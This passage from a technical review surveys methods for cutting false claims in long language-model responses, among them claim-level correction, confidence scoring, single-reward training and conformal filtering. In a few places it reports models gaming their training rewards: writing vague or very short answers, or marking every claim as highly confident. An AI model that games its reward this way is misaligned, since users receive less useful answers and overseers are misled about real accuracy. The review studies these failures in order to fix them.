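| Trained model, corrections and retractions inserted | 9.6 | 35 |
| After subtracting the errors they resolve | 7.4 | 13 |

The first 10 points come from the trained model making fewer false claims even without the detector, although training rewarded only its corrections and retractions. It still makes about 63 claims per response, so it has not simply become briefer.

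The next 35 points come from the effect of inserted passages on later text. Once a response contains corrections, the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of it. The drop in the number of claims, from 63 to 59, explains little of the difference.

Most of this effect does not seem to require good corrections. The untrained Gemma resolved only about a fifth of the errors the detector caught, but inserting its attempted corrections still cut false claims from 17.5 to 13.0 per response. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the inserted passages prompt the model to be more cautious.

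The last 13 points came directly from the corrections and retractions, which resolved about 3.1 false claims per response but damaged 0.9 true ones that the detector had wrongly flagged.

The detector caught 56% of the false claims, and 85% of its flags were right. Of the false claims it caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. As shares of all false claims in the text, that is:

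- 12% corrected
- 20% retracted
- 24% caught but mishandled
- 44% missed

The detector had scored 0.94 in earlier tests, where Gemini had already marked the boundaries of each claim. In use, the first probe had to find those boundaries, and the 0.7 threshold, set to avoid false alarms, also reduced the number of detections.

Much of the benefit is available without reinforcement learning:

| System, with passages inserted in the text | Reduction in hallucinations |
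|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma, one attempt per claim | 31% |
| Gemma fine-tuned on the labelled corrections and retractions | 39% |
| Gemma trained on the probes' scores, one attempt | 57% |
| The same model, best of 32 attempts | 58% |

The fine-tuning result comes from a single run. The 31% and 57% figures follow from the counts in the full results.

Gemini labelled the training data and graded the final responses, using the same prompts and tools for both. If it consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes will learn the mistake and Gemini will count it as correct when grading. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but do not report how often Gemini was wrong. The 58% would be more convincing if a different checker had confirmed it.

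About 3% of responses went off course after a bad correction. In one, on *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrongly stated that it did not know the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had just written. Scores on most standard tests changed by less than a point, though the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

### Choosing among attempts at one claim

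This system applies best-of-N to a single flagged claim instead of a full response. It samples several attempts at the claim and takes a majority vote on whether to keep, retract or correct it. It then returns the highest-scoring attempt among those that chose the winning action.

Prasad and colleagues tested this on the original Gemma with up to 256 attempts. They scored the same attempts separately with the probes and with Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. The middle columns show the share of detected errors that the chosen attempt corrected or properly retracted. The last column covers true claims that the detector wrongly flagged.

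| Attempts | Errors resolved, probes choose | Errors resolved, Gemma's ratings choose | True claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 17.1% | 37% |
| 2 | 19.7% | 18.4% | 23% |
| 8 | 26.4% | 21.1% | 9% |
| 32 | 30.7% | 21.8% | 3% |
| 256 | 34.5% | 21.9% | 0.5% |

With the probes, the success rate doubled and was still rising at 256 attempts, whereas with Gemma's ratings it hardly improved after eight. Both methods used the same attempts and the same vote on the action, so the 12.6-point gap at 256 attempts is due entirely to the scorer. (The paper's text puts the gap at nearly 15 points, but its detailed results show 12.6.) Gemma's activations therefore contain information about a correction's quality that is missing from its ratings. In an earlier version of the project, training the model on its own ratings made it hallucinate more.

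Selecting corrections one claim at a time also helps, as in the earlier example of choosing a long response passage by passage. A good correction of Afonso's birth year won't be rejected because of an unrelated mistake elsewhere. More samples are useful here because the scorer is informative and evaluates only one claim. The study did not test the same probes on a choice among full responses, so it cannot show how much each advantage contributes.

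The last column shows the usual weakness of voting, which is that it favors the model's most common response even when that response is wrong. A single attempt kept 37% of the true claims that the detector had wrongly flagged, but a vote among 256 attempts kept almost none, because Gemma usually changed a flagged claim. Keeping a claim never earned any reward, so training had the same effect, and almost every false alarm damages a true claim.

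Once the model had been trained, sampling raised the overall reduction only from 57% to 58%. Training had already made good attempts more common, so selecting among attempts helped less.

### False steps behind right answers

Reinforcement learning can also reward the reasoning that leads to an answer. Many reasoning models are trained with a reward that depends only on the final answer. Suppose a model is asked who the mother of Afonso II of Portugal was, and it reasons in three sentences: "Afonso II was the son of Sancho I. Sancho was the first king of Portugal. Sancho married Dulce of Barcelona." The model's answer, Dulce, is right, but Sancho was the second king. Rewarding the answer makes all three sentences more likely, including the false one.

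Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that such rewards increase hallucination. They examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got wrong. Most of R1's errors came from false reasoning steps. The second most common type of error was a final answer that contradicted correct reasoning. The sample excludes R1's right answers, so it does not show how often a right answer follows from a false step.

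Their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), compares each sentence of reasoning with passages from Wikipedia. The sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. With f(j) for the score of sentence j among N sentences, the reward for a response is

R = (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) + (1/N) × Σ f(j).

The response about Afonso's mother gets 1 + (1 − 1 + 1)/3 = 1.33. Suppose a second response correctly names Sancho as Afonso's father but incorrectly states that Sancho married Urraca of Castile, and answers Urraca. It gets 0 + (1 − 1)/2 = 0.

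Standard training would compare the two rewards with their average, then make every token of the first response more likely and every token of the second less likely. FSPO reverses this for sentences whose own scores conflict with it, making the false sentence in the better response less likely and the true sentence in the worse response more likely.

Li and Ng used FSPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 maths problems. The model's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. Ordinary training on answers can also improve maths, but FSPO did better than two simpler versions of the method, one that trained on answers alone and one that added the sentence scores to the total reward without treating individual sentences differently.

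The largest gain, from 48.0% to 83.0%, was on HaluEval-QA, in which a model chooses the correct answer from two options. Guessing would score about 50%, yet some of the reasoning models in the comparison scored between 12% and 34%. They probably often failed to answer in the required format, so this test may partly measure formatting. None of the hallucination tests measured the number of false claims in a long response.

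### Training a confidence score for each claim

A model could also avoid false claims by leaving out the ones it is unsure of, provided that its confidence is informative. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to list its claims with a confidence score for each before it writes the response. Their method, CURE, has three stages:

1. The model learns the format from examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the model's reasoning.
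2. The model learns to assign better confidence scores. VeriScore checks its claims, and another model rewrites the confidence scores to match the results while leaving the claims unchanged. Training makes the rewritten version more likely than the original.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards true claims. It adjusts only the tokens that state the claims, so that it does not disturb the confidence scores.

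With z(k) equal to 1 if claim k is true and 0 if it is false, the reward in the third stage is

R = Σ (z(k) − 0.6), with the sum running over all claims.

A true claim therefore adds 0.4 and a false one subtracts 0.6, so adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being true. The biography of Afonso with 15 true claims and five false ones scores 15 × 0.4 − 5 × 0.6 = 3. Deleting the false claims raises this to 6. The longer version, with 20 true claims and ten false ones, scores only 2, although it had a higher F1@20 than the original. A response that breaks the format rules scores −1.

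When the finished model answers a question, the software keeps only the claims with a confidence of at least 0.8, and the model writes its response from them. The table shows the precision of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.5% | 45.7% |
| After stage 1 | 83.7% | 49.2% |
| After stage 2 | 89.8% | 64.7% |
| After stage 3 | 90.2% | 65.9% |

On biographies, most of the gain came from training the confidence scores, probably because better scores let the 0.8 threshold remove more of the false claims. The reward for true claims added only 1.2 points. The comparison with the original model is not perfectly even, because VeriScore extracted that model's claims, while CURE's model listed its own.

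The confidence scores are still far from reliable. They scored 0.669 on LongFact and 0.676 on biographies at telling true claims from false ones. The original model's token probabilities did slightly better on biographies, at 0.691. Obeso and colleagues' probes scored much higher on long responses, but those tests used different models and labels, and evaluated entities instead of claims.

Liu and Wang also tried to train accuracy and confidence together with a single reward. About 95% of the confidence scores were above 0.9. As the model made more true claims, high confidence became right more often, so the easiest way to earn reward was to be confident about everything. The reward also compared responses that contained different claims, and differences in accuracy outweighed differences in the quality of the confidence scores. The second stage of CURE removes this problem because the two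 versions being compared contain the same claims.

### Writing only from reliable steps

Calibration-Aware Generation, the method in *Only Say What You Know*, labels the steps of a model's reasoning instead of giving each claim a number. The researchers prepare the training data as follows:

1. The model reasons about a question and answers it.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step. A step counts as reliable if the supported share of its claims reaches a threshold, and unreliable otherwise.
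3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps, without adding new information.

In a sample of 1,000 answers, this rewriting raised average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model then learns to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer in one pass, so it needs no checker when it answers a user.

The threshold reflects how bad a false claim is compared with how useful a true one is. If a true claim is worth g and a false one costs c, including a claim with probability p of being true is worthwhile when

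p × g > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (g + c).

At a threshold of 0.4, which worked well in the experiments, a false claim counts as two-thirds as bad as a true one is good. At CURE's threshold of 0.8, it counts as four times as bad. The best threshold is probably different for a medical question than for a list of film suggestions.

The table shows averages over five sets of prompts, before and after training.

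| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% → 64.1% | 75.0% → 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% → 70.8% | 79.4% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% → 72.5% | 79.9% → 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% → 70.4% | 67.7% → 79.0% |

Precision rose by 7.5 to 10.6 points, compared with at most 2.4 for two methods that gave each response a single reward. Recall fell for the three Qwen models but rose for Llama, possibly because the researchers first had to train Llama to reason. A further round of training, in which a larger model guided a smaller one, restored some of the lost recall. For Qwen3-8B, recall rose from 73.1% to 76.8%, while precision fell to 69.7%.

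The answers also became 56% to 63% shorter in the three Qwen models tested for length. They may have lost more true claims than the recall figures show, because recall stops rising once a response reaches its target number of true claims.

The labels influence what the model writes. When the researchers changed unreliable labels to reliable ones, the answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. Training on the rewritten answers without the labels also gave weaker results. For Qwen3-14B, the F1 score on biographies was 43.5 before training, 48.1 with rewritten answers alone and 54.7 with rewritten answers and labels.

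Putting retrieved documents in the prompt made a much larger difference. With them, the untrained Qwen3-14B scored 87.6 on the same biographies, and Calibration-Aware Generation raised the score only to 89.9.

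## Is claim-by-claim treatment necessary?

Methods that work on single claims have reduced the number of false statements in long responses, but that doesn't show that nothing else would. The case for calling them necessary rests on four premises:

1. Long responses mix true and false claims.
2. Returning one sample unchanged cannot separate them.
3. Signals about single claims are reliable enough to act on.
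4. Acting on those signals costs less than it saves.

Even if all four are true, another remedy might work as well. Developers could train the model to make fewer false claims, or give it documents to write from.

### Mixed responses and unchanged samples

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 170 answers from eleven models to 85 questions about misleading information from Japanese social media. The answers contained 1,913 claims, about 11 each. Professional annotators judged every claim against web pages from approved sources, and 21% of the claims they could settle were false. About 22% of the claims that directly answered the question were false, the same share as among supplementary claims.

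Short responses from newer models with web access are less likely to mix correct and incorrect claims. OpenAI's figures for gpt-5-thinking on ChatGPT traffic imply about one incorrect claim in every three responses, so at least two-thirds of the responses should contain none. Long text written from memory still usually contains both correct and incorrect claims.

When a sample contains both correct and incorrect claims, returning it unchanged keeps both. Selection can reduce errors only by picking a sample that has fewer, and the chance of finding one with none falls quickly as responses get longer.

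### Training with one reward per response

The step from these facts to "necessary" is weak because training can change what the samples contain. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained Qwen3-8B with a method called Binary RAR, short for binary retrieval-augmented reward. It never splits a response into claims during training:

1. The model writes several responses to a prompt.
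2. For each response, software retrieves related passages from a stored set of web pages.
3. A larger model reads the whole response and the passages together and looks for contradictions.
4. The response gets a reward of 1 if there are none and 0 otherwise.
5. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

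The size of each adjustment depends on the response's advantage,

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

calculated over the responses to the same prompt. If one response in eight passes, its advantage is 0.875/0.33, or about 2.6, and each of the others gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, the prompt teaches the model nothing about accuracy. A stricter test that required evidence for every claim would probably fail nearly every long response, so it helps that Binary RAR penalises only contradictions.

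After training, the biographies were less than half as long but contained almost as many true claims. The last three rows follow from the first two:

| Per biography | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 30.0 | 13.6 |
| True claims | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Unsupported claims | 21.2 | 5.0 |
| Precision | 29% | 63% |
| F1@20 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

Chen, Asai and colleagues report hallucination rates of 76.2% before training and 45.8% after, which correspond to lower precisions of 24% and 54%. The precisions are probably lower because the researchers averaged the rates of individual biographies, so a short biography of an obscure person counted as much as a long one. Either way, precision rose by 30 points or more, and the user needs only one response and no further checks.

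*Learning to Reason for Factuality* also gives each response a single reward, but calculates it from claims that VeriScore has checked one by one. With S true claims among T, the reward is

S/(1 + T) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the response to the original model's, otherwise 0).

The main version sets λ to 0 and μ to 0.1, so it has no explicit reward for detail. Across six sets of prompts, it raised the precision of Llama-3.1-8B from 45.0% to 68.1%. Supported claims per response rose 23%, from 23.5 to 29.0, while unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8. On biographies alone, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half of the claims were still unsupported.

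### Why a coarse reward can teach

A single score gives very little information about which claims in a response are false. If a grader reports that 15 of 20 claims are true, the five false ones could be any of 15,504 combinations, so an editor couldn't correct the text from the score alone.

Training instead has to find habits that lower the score on average. Suppose a model writes 19 claims, each true with probability 0.8, and sometimes adds a guessed date that is false 80% of the time. The guess adds 0.8 false claims on average. But the number of false claims among the other 19 also varies, so the difference between one response with the guess and one without has a standard deviation of 2.5. The response with the guess will often have fewer false claims. Averaging over 1,000 such pairs reduces the standard deviation to 2.5/√1,000, or 0.08, which makes a difference of 0.8 easy to detect.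 The model can therefore learn to stop guessing dates even though no reward applied specifically to a date.

Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, used the same score to select responses and to train a model. They drew 30 samples and grouped similar sentences, as Atomic Self-Consistency does. A response gains a point for each sentence that shares its group with at least one other sentence and loses a point for each sentence that stands alone. For training, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and made the higher-scoring one more likely. The table gives their results for biographies by Phi-3-mini, a small open model. The number of unsupported claims is calculated from the other two columns.

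| Use of the score | Precision | Claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 85.3 | 49 |
| Selecting a response | 45.7% | 84.5 | 46 |
| Training, then one response | 51.8% | 67.1 | 32 |
| Training, then selecting | 54.0% | 70.7 | 33 |

Selection gained 2.8 points and training gained 8.9. The score comes only from agreement between samples, so neither gain depended on outside evidence. A second round of training raised the model's agreement score further but lowered precision to 48.2%, so a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

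Fine-tuning a model on good responses does not always reduce hallucination much. When Chen, Asai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the most factual of eight responses to each prompt, its hallucination rate on biographies fell only from 76.2% to 75.3%. The best of the eight still contains false claims, and the model learns to imitate those too. A similar step in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* raised precision by 10.9 points, but it also taught the model to reason before answering and cut the number of supported claims by a quarter.

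These results show that a developer can remove many false claims without treating claims separately each time a user asks a question, but they do not show that claim-level information is unnecessary. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* checks every claim during training, and even Binary RAR's checker has to detect one contradicted statement in a page of text. The trained models still make false claims, and removing those from a finished response requires locating them.

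Training on finer signals may also work better. *Only Say What You Know* compared its labels for single reasoning steps with both kinds of reward for whole responses. For Qwen3-8B, the average F1 score was 65.6 before training, 65.2 with the VeriScore reward, 65.8 with Binary RAR and 69.1 with step labels. Binary RAR barely raised the score here, although it had worked well on the same model in its original study. The two studies used different measures and training prompts, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, so the size of the step labels' advantage is uncertain.

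### Errors in splitting and checking

Software has to extract and judge a claim before it can act on it. Extraction now works fairly well. When Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 extracted claims by hand, only one misstated the original text, and 13 made no sense without their context. *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 passages. Correcting them changed the average score across all 120 by only 0.006.

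Poor splitting can still matter in particular cases. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that an extracted claim can be true but misrepresent the sentence it came from. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker can accept a statement with several parts because the evidence supports one of them.

Splitting a statement into parts helps most when the statement is complex. In *CREDENCE* (2026), splitting raised checking accuracy by 25.8 points on scientific claims but by only 0.2 points on claims that were already simple. However, the software accepted a statement if most of its parts passed, so it could accept one with two true parts and one false part.

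Judging the claims is harder. All six language models that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. The models' scores also dropped when they had to find the relevant passage in longer or multiple sources. Human annotators could not settle 29% of the claims, although they had more than nine candidate pages per claim on average.

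Whether such a checker is good enough depends on how the software uses its verdicts. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, 65% of the claims the automatic checker rejected were false, so deleting 100 rejected claims would remove 65 false ones and 35 true ones. Deleting them is worthwhile if a false claim does at least 35/65, or about 54%, as much harm as a true claim does good.

### Conformal factuality

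Instead of trusting a checker's scores directly, a developer can measure how often they mislead and set the threshold accordingly. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique for turning unreliable scores into a guaranteed error rate. The developer first chooses α, the share of responses that may contain an error, and then:

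1. Collects responses to n prompts, splits them into claims and has people label each claim true or false.
2. Scores every claim, for example by how many of five other samples contain it.
3. Finds the safe cut-off for each response, which is the lowest one that leaves only true claims there and at every stricter setting.
4. Sorts the n cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes number k, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α) rounded up.
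5. Deletes every claim below that cut-off from each new response and merges the rest into a text.

The guarantee is

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof relies on ranking the safe cut-offs. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the n labelled ones, its safe cut-off is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list. With 49 labelled responses and α = 0.2, k is 40. The new response's safe cut-off has an 80% chance of being among the lowest 40 of the 50, and in those cases the chosen cut-off is strict enough.

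The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, because the method compensates by deleting more claims. Suppose a biography of Afonso II names the wrong mother and four of the five other samples repeat the error. The safe cut-off for that biography must then be above four, so only claims found in all five samples are kept. If many labelled responses contain errors that recur across samples like this, the cut-off becomes strict for all responses.

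In tests with GPT-4, deleting about half of the claims raised the share of biographies without any false claim from about 25% to 80%. On questions people typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free responses by about 15 percentage points. These figures are rough because Mohri and Hashimoto labelled only 50 responses for each task.

The guarantee leaves out several things that a user might expect it to cover:

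- **Each kind of question.** It is an average over prompts. A system could be free of errors on 98% of famous people and 62% of obscure ones and still meet a target of 80%.
- **A particular set of labelled responses.** When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data in half, the error-free share varied with a standard deviation of about nine points.
- **Usefulness.** An empty response contains no false claims and counts as correct.
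- **Coherence.** Each remaining step of a proof can be true even though the step that connected them is gone. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to require that the remaining claims also fit together.
- **New conditions.** The labelled responses have to resemble the ones that users will receive.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set the cut-off with claims from GPT-4 and applied it to responses from smaller open models. The share of error-free responses could then fall below the target, most clearly on maths problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the labelled data brought the share back to the target, but many more responses ended up empty.

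### Lost facts, vague text and computing costs

Filtering claims can remove true ones. In the tests of Integrative Decoding, rewriting from endorsed claims cut recall by 13 to 23 points. Training that rewards only accuracy can also lose true claims. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B with different mixtures of two rewards. One is the average truthfulness score of a response's claims. The other is based on how many facts from a checklist the response covers and gets right, where the checklist contains facts found in the original model's samples and confirmed using Wikipedia.

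| Reward | Precision on biographies | Recall at 32 on Wikipedia topics | Preferred to original on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8% | 0.661 | |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 36.8% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 95.0% |
| Half of each | 61.2% | 0.681 | 94.6% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone raised precision by 23 points but cut recall by nearly half. The mixture kept most of the gain in precision and slightly improved recall. Developers can therefore improve accuracy without losing so much recall.

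Vague or irrelevant text is harder to detect because each claim in it may be true. In an early experiment for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said that few details were available, then listed correct facts about immigration law. A model rewarded only for precision and detail reached 74.5% precision, but a judge preferred its responses over the original model's only 36.9% of the time. When the reward combined precision with the judge's preference, that figure rose to 54.4%.

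Chen, Asai and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, while with Binary RAR it was 53.9. But Binary RAR also had a shortcut, because the model learned to write very short responses when the penalty for moving away from the original model was too weak. Training without claim-level scores therefore still requires measuring how much information a response contains.

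Editing a text to match evidence can also change its point. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) cites a comparison of two editing systems that revised the same drafts using the same retrieved documents. EFEC raised the score for support from sources by 12.9 points but preserved the draft's original intent in only 16% of cases. RARR raised the score by 8.0 points and preserved the intent in 90% of cases.

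Checking costs also rise with the number of claims, as *ElementCheck* (2026) notes. Human checking cost Niwa and colleagues about $7.50 per claim, or $375 for a response with 50 claims. Software is far cheaper, and it is getting faster and cheaper still. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* cut VeriScore's time from two minutes per response to under five seconds by running the checks in parallel. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did about as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. For most uses, losing true or relevant content is probably now a bigger concern than the cost of computing.

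### Giving the model documents

Retrieval gives the model relevant documents before it writes, so it can supply a fact the model never learned, which sampling, voting and filtering cannot do. Chen, Chen and colleagues asked for biographies of little-known people and put the subject's Wikipedia page in the prompt. The small Qwen3-4B then did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though a real system would first have to find the right page.

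Retrieval can improve the claims around an answer as well as the answer itself. Huang cites a test of GPT-4 on 500 questions, many about changing facts. Search results raised its accuracy by 31.4 points when graders focused on the main answer and by 47.0 points when they checked every assertion. The gains shrank as the number of search results grew. On the stricter measure, going from one result to five added 9.2 points, while going from ten to fifteen added 2.0.

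The output still needs checking because retrieval can fail. The search may miss the right document or return an outdated one, such as a page that names the previous holder of an office. Sources may conflict, and pages that seem independent may all copy one article. The model may ignore a correct passage or add a detail that the passage doesn't contain.

Retrieval makes claims easier to check, since software can compare each one with the documents the model used. But this comparison tests only whether the text matches its source, so a biography that repeats an error from a genealogy would pass.

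### Matching the remedy to the error

Huang suggests choosing a remedy based on what evidence would settle the question and when that evidence can still affect the answer. The model's own samples are enough to settle Afonso's birth year, but not his mother's name.

| Kind of error | Suitable remedy | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong final answer, with the right one more common across samples | Majority voting | Selects any wrong answer that is more common |
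| A wrong final answer, with a right one that is rare but easy to verify | Best-of-N with a reliable checker | Needs at least one right sample |
| False claims in a long response that differ between samples | Voting on or merging single claims | Loses true claims that few samples mention |
| A false claim that most samples repeat | Checking against a source, or against a model with different errors | The source or second model may share the error |
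| A fact the model never learned | Retrieval, or leaving the claim out | The search may return nothing useful |
| A correct document that the model misread or ignored | Comparing each claim with the document | Cannot detect errors in the document |
| A general habit of guessing | Training with one reward per response | Some false claims remain, and responses may become short or vague |
| Too many responses with any error at all | Conformal factuality | Needs labelled responses like those in use, and may delete nearly everything |
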